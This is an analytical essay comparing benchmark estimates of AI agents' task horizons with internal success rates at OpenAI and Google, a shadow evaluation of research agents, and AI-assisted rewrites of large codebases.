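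The difference also makes the trend harder to interpret. Suppose a team gives agents only these two types of task, and the share of monitoring rises from a quarter to a half. The team's overall success rate would rise from 39% to 52% even if the agents didn't improve. OpenAI's September report found a notable increase in monitoring between January and August, and the November report cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. A change in the mix of tasks seems unlikely to fully explain a doubling in one band and a near tripling in the other, but it could explain some of the increase.

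A task that an agent doesn't finish alone may still succeed. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, the 35% of tasks that agents completed alone would be less than half of all successes, so more than 70% of these tasks would have succeeded. This is only a rough indication, because the two reports use different periods and methods. A researcher may also have intervened to rescue an agent from a serious mistake, or simply to add a requirement missing from the original request.

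OpenAI's researchers value the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Researchers also complained about agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". These views are consistent if agents save a lot of time on work that someone else plans and checks.

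According to Google DeepMind figures reported in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The 88% is not a failure rate, because it includes changes that needed a single correction as well as changes that a person mostly wrote. Still, it shows that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much work people can leave to it.

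### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam compares these company figures with METR's time horizons and calculates that, at 80% success, benchmarks imply horizons 33 times as long as the one seen inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

In another comparison, Naam puts a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons are therefore about 12 minutes and 9 minutes, so agents at these companies reach 80% success without help only on tasks that would take a person roughly ten minutes.

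OpenAI's published figures lead to a similar answer. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two bands, a curve of METR's type through success rates of 46% at 2.8 hours and 35% at 5.7 hours crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The 16-minute figure is an extrapolation far beyond the two points, but it is close enough to 12 minutes to make Naam's estimate plausible.

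The size of the gap also depends on the success rate used. At 50%, METR's 27 hours would compare with about 2.2 hours, a ratio of 12. The curve through OpenAI's data falls slowly as tasks get longer, which suggests that agents often fail on its tasks for reasons that have little to do with length. Such failures hardly affect a 50% horizon but can make an 80% horizon very short.

Naam's essay drew several objections, and OpenAI's caution about delegation is grounds for another. The table shows how some possible corrections, each applied alone, would change the 33-fold gap.

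| Correction | Remaining gap |
| --- | --- |
| Use METR's November measurements instead of extrapolated horizons | About 27 times |
| Assume that 10% of the delegated tasks were impossible | About 21 times |
| Assume that 20% of the delegated tasks were impossible | About 12 times |
| Assume that METR's human times are 2.3 times too long | About 14 times |
| Assume that OpenAI's time estimates are for people who already know the project | 2 to 7 times |

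Naam estimates the benchmark horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A 33-fold gap from 12 minutes implies an 80% horizon of between six and seven hours for OpenAI's models. The best model in METR's November study probably has an 80% horizon of a little over five hours, so using METR's measurements instead removes little of the gap.

The objection is stronger against Naam's claim that the gap is widening quickly. That claim relies partly on the reconstructed 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 1. In November, METR reported a horizon of about the same length for the best public models, but at 50% success. The reconstructed horizon and the 133-fold gap that depends on it are therefore probably both several times too large.

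Researchers may give agents harder work as the models improve, which would make success rates rise more slowly than ability. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, provides some evidence that people do this. Among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share who submitted at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

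OpenAI's bands already separate tasks by length, so longer requests can't explain the low success rate on tasks of two to four hours. Tasks within a band could still have become harder in other ways, such as having vaguer goals. Such a shift would better explain why internal horizons might grow slowly than why they were so short to begin with. People can also bias the results upward by delegating only tasks they expect the AI to complete.

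Benchmark designers try to remove tasks that nobody can do, but a researcher may ask an agent to make an unsound idea work, or to fix a program without giving it access to the necessary files. Nobody has published the share of such tasks at OpenAI. If it were 20%, agents would have to complete every feasible task to reach 80% success on the whole set. Counting only feasible tasks would raise the 80% horizon in the calculation above from 16 minutes to 44, but most of the gap would remain.

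Anthropic might get much more out of its agents than other companies do. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR's estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

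Neither figure is a success rate for unsupervised work, so they can't show that Anthropic's internal horizon is longer. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI's data casts doubt on METR's conclusion about Anthropic, because the two companies' models are close in ability. At OpenAI, agent use rose steeply while the number of experiments per researcher nearly leveled off. The companies may use their models differently, but Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score about the same on the Remote Labor Index, which makes a 33-fold difference in ability hard to believe.

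The last two rows of the table concern how human time is measured. The factor of 2.3 is the possible error that ErnestScribbler calculated. It could run in either direction, so correcting it could also widen the gap. The larger issue is that METR's contractors, who were new to the project, took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier counts a task as 12 minutes for a researcher who knows the code, one of METR's contractors might need 1 to 3.5 hours. OpenAI doesn't specify whose time its estimates represent, and METR's ratio comes from only a few jobs, but this difference could be the biggest cause of the gap.

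Together with a modest share of impossible tasks, it could reduce the gap to between one and four. Even then, Naam's practical warning would still hold. A manager who took METR's horizon to mean hours of the company's own work, and expected agents to succeed unaided on tasks of that length, could be wrong by a factor of 10 or more.

The results from freelance projects also suggest that agents' performance depends on more than whether the work is a benchmark or real. Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of projects with a median length of 11.5 hours, while OpenAI's agents completed 35% of tasks half as long. The models and the kinds of work differ, but so do the instructions. Researchers had checked that the freelance projects' briefs and files were complete, whereas a colleague's request often depends on information that nobody wrote down.

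### Two research questions, two rejections

OpenAI's figures cover tasks that researchers thought worth delegating, most of them parts of something larger. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a whole research question. They call their method a shadow evaluation, and it works like this:

1. Find a good research paper that isn't public yet, so that the agent can't have seen its findings.
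2. Have the paper's authors write down its central question without hinting at promising approaches.
3. Give an agent the question and enough time and money to answer it.
4. Have the same authors review the agent's paper as they would a submission to a top conference.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike what it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for running the model, graphics processors for experiments, and full web access. The authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

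The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and produced complete papers. The researchers had to patch one fault in the scaffold and later asked for clearer writing, but they didn't help with the experiments. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this before the study, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

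The agents' judgment was much weaker. In the data-detection project, the agent rejected all six approaches it considered within the first 14 hours, using small or artificial tests. With 110 hours left before the original deadline, it settled on arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents also asked other AI models to review their drafts. These reviewers never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and each left more than half of its model budget unspent.

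Two failures alone would be weak statistical evidence, since an agent that succeeded 75% of the time would fail twice in a row about 6% of the time. The detailed reviews, the records of what the agents did, and a further test are stronger evidence. In that test, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-detection question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and it too ran weak experiments and made no new contribution. It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days. It did find and use a real dataset, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied mostly on artificial changes to the data.

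The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been too harsh. The agents also had no option to submit a report saying that they had failed. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. None of this seems likely to turn a 1 or a 2 into an acceptance. A better reason for caution is that several stronger models have appeared since the study. On the Remote Labor Index, a single new model doubled the best score.

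The study shows that success in engineering didn't predict success in research for the same agent in the same week. In an earlier experiment, a similar setup with Opus 4.6 built and released an iPhone app by itself. Arvind Narayanan, a member of the team, argues that better research agents still wouldn't remove the need for people. He thinks AI can take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving people the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks. That fits OpenAI's data, but two research papers can't establish a prediction about all cognitive work.

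### Half a million lines in 11 days

Some large software projects have gone far better than benchmarks would suggest. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude translated Bun, the program he created for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

GitHub took about three and a half months to rewrite the software that runs its Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that one engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work with AI. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

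In June, no agent solved as many as 30% of the tasks on SWE-Marathon, which includes several jobs of this kind. The agents worked alone and got no credit for a nearly finished program. An engineer supervising a rewrite can stop an agent that is repeating a mistake, change the plan, or restart part of the work. Supervised rewrites therefore show what an agent and a skilled person can do together, and the person remains responsible for the result.

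The Bun rewrite averaged about 49,000 lines a day, or about 100 lines a minute over an eight-hour day. At that speed, a supervisor can't rely mainly on reading the code, and has to use automatic checks and look closely at only a small part of the output.

Software rewrites are unusually well suited to such checks. As with gotree and atlas, the old program supplies the right answers, and tests that run it from outside can also run the new version. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no comparable reference, because nobody could give them a program that computed whether a research idea was good. Even with a rewrite, it may take months to find out whether the new code is hard to maintain.

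The third problem is that people mostly write about the projects that worked. If 30 teams attempt a rewrite and each has a 10% chance of success, about three will succeed. Three success stories could also come from only three attempts, and a reader can't tell which happened without knowing how many teams failed. Kirgis and colleagues make the same criticism of companies that submit AI-written papers to conferences, since a company can announce an acceptance without mentioning the rejections.

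The rewrites are still impressive examples of what is possible, even though they were selected. But a company planning its own rewrite needs to know how often rewrites fail and how many hours of supervision they take, including abandoned ones. OpenAI's internal figures are more useful for this because they count failed sessions as well as successful ones, whenever the classifier can tell whether a session succeeded.
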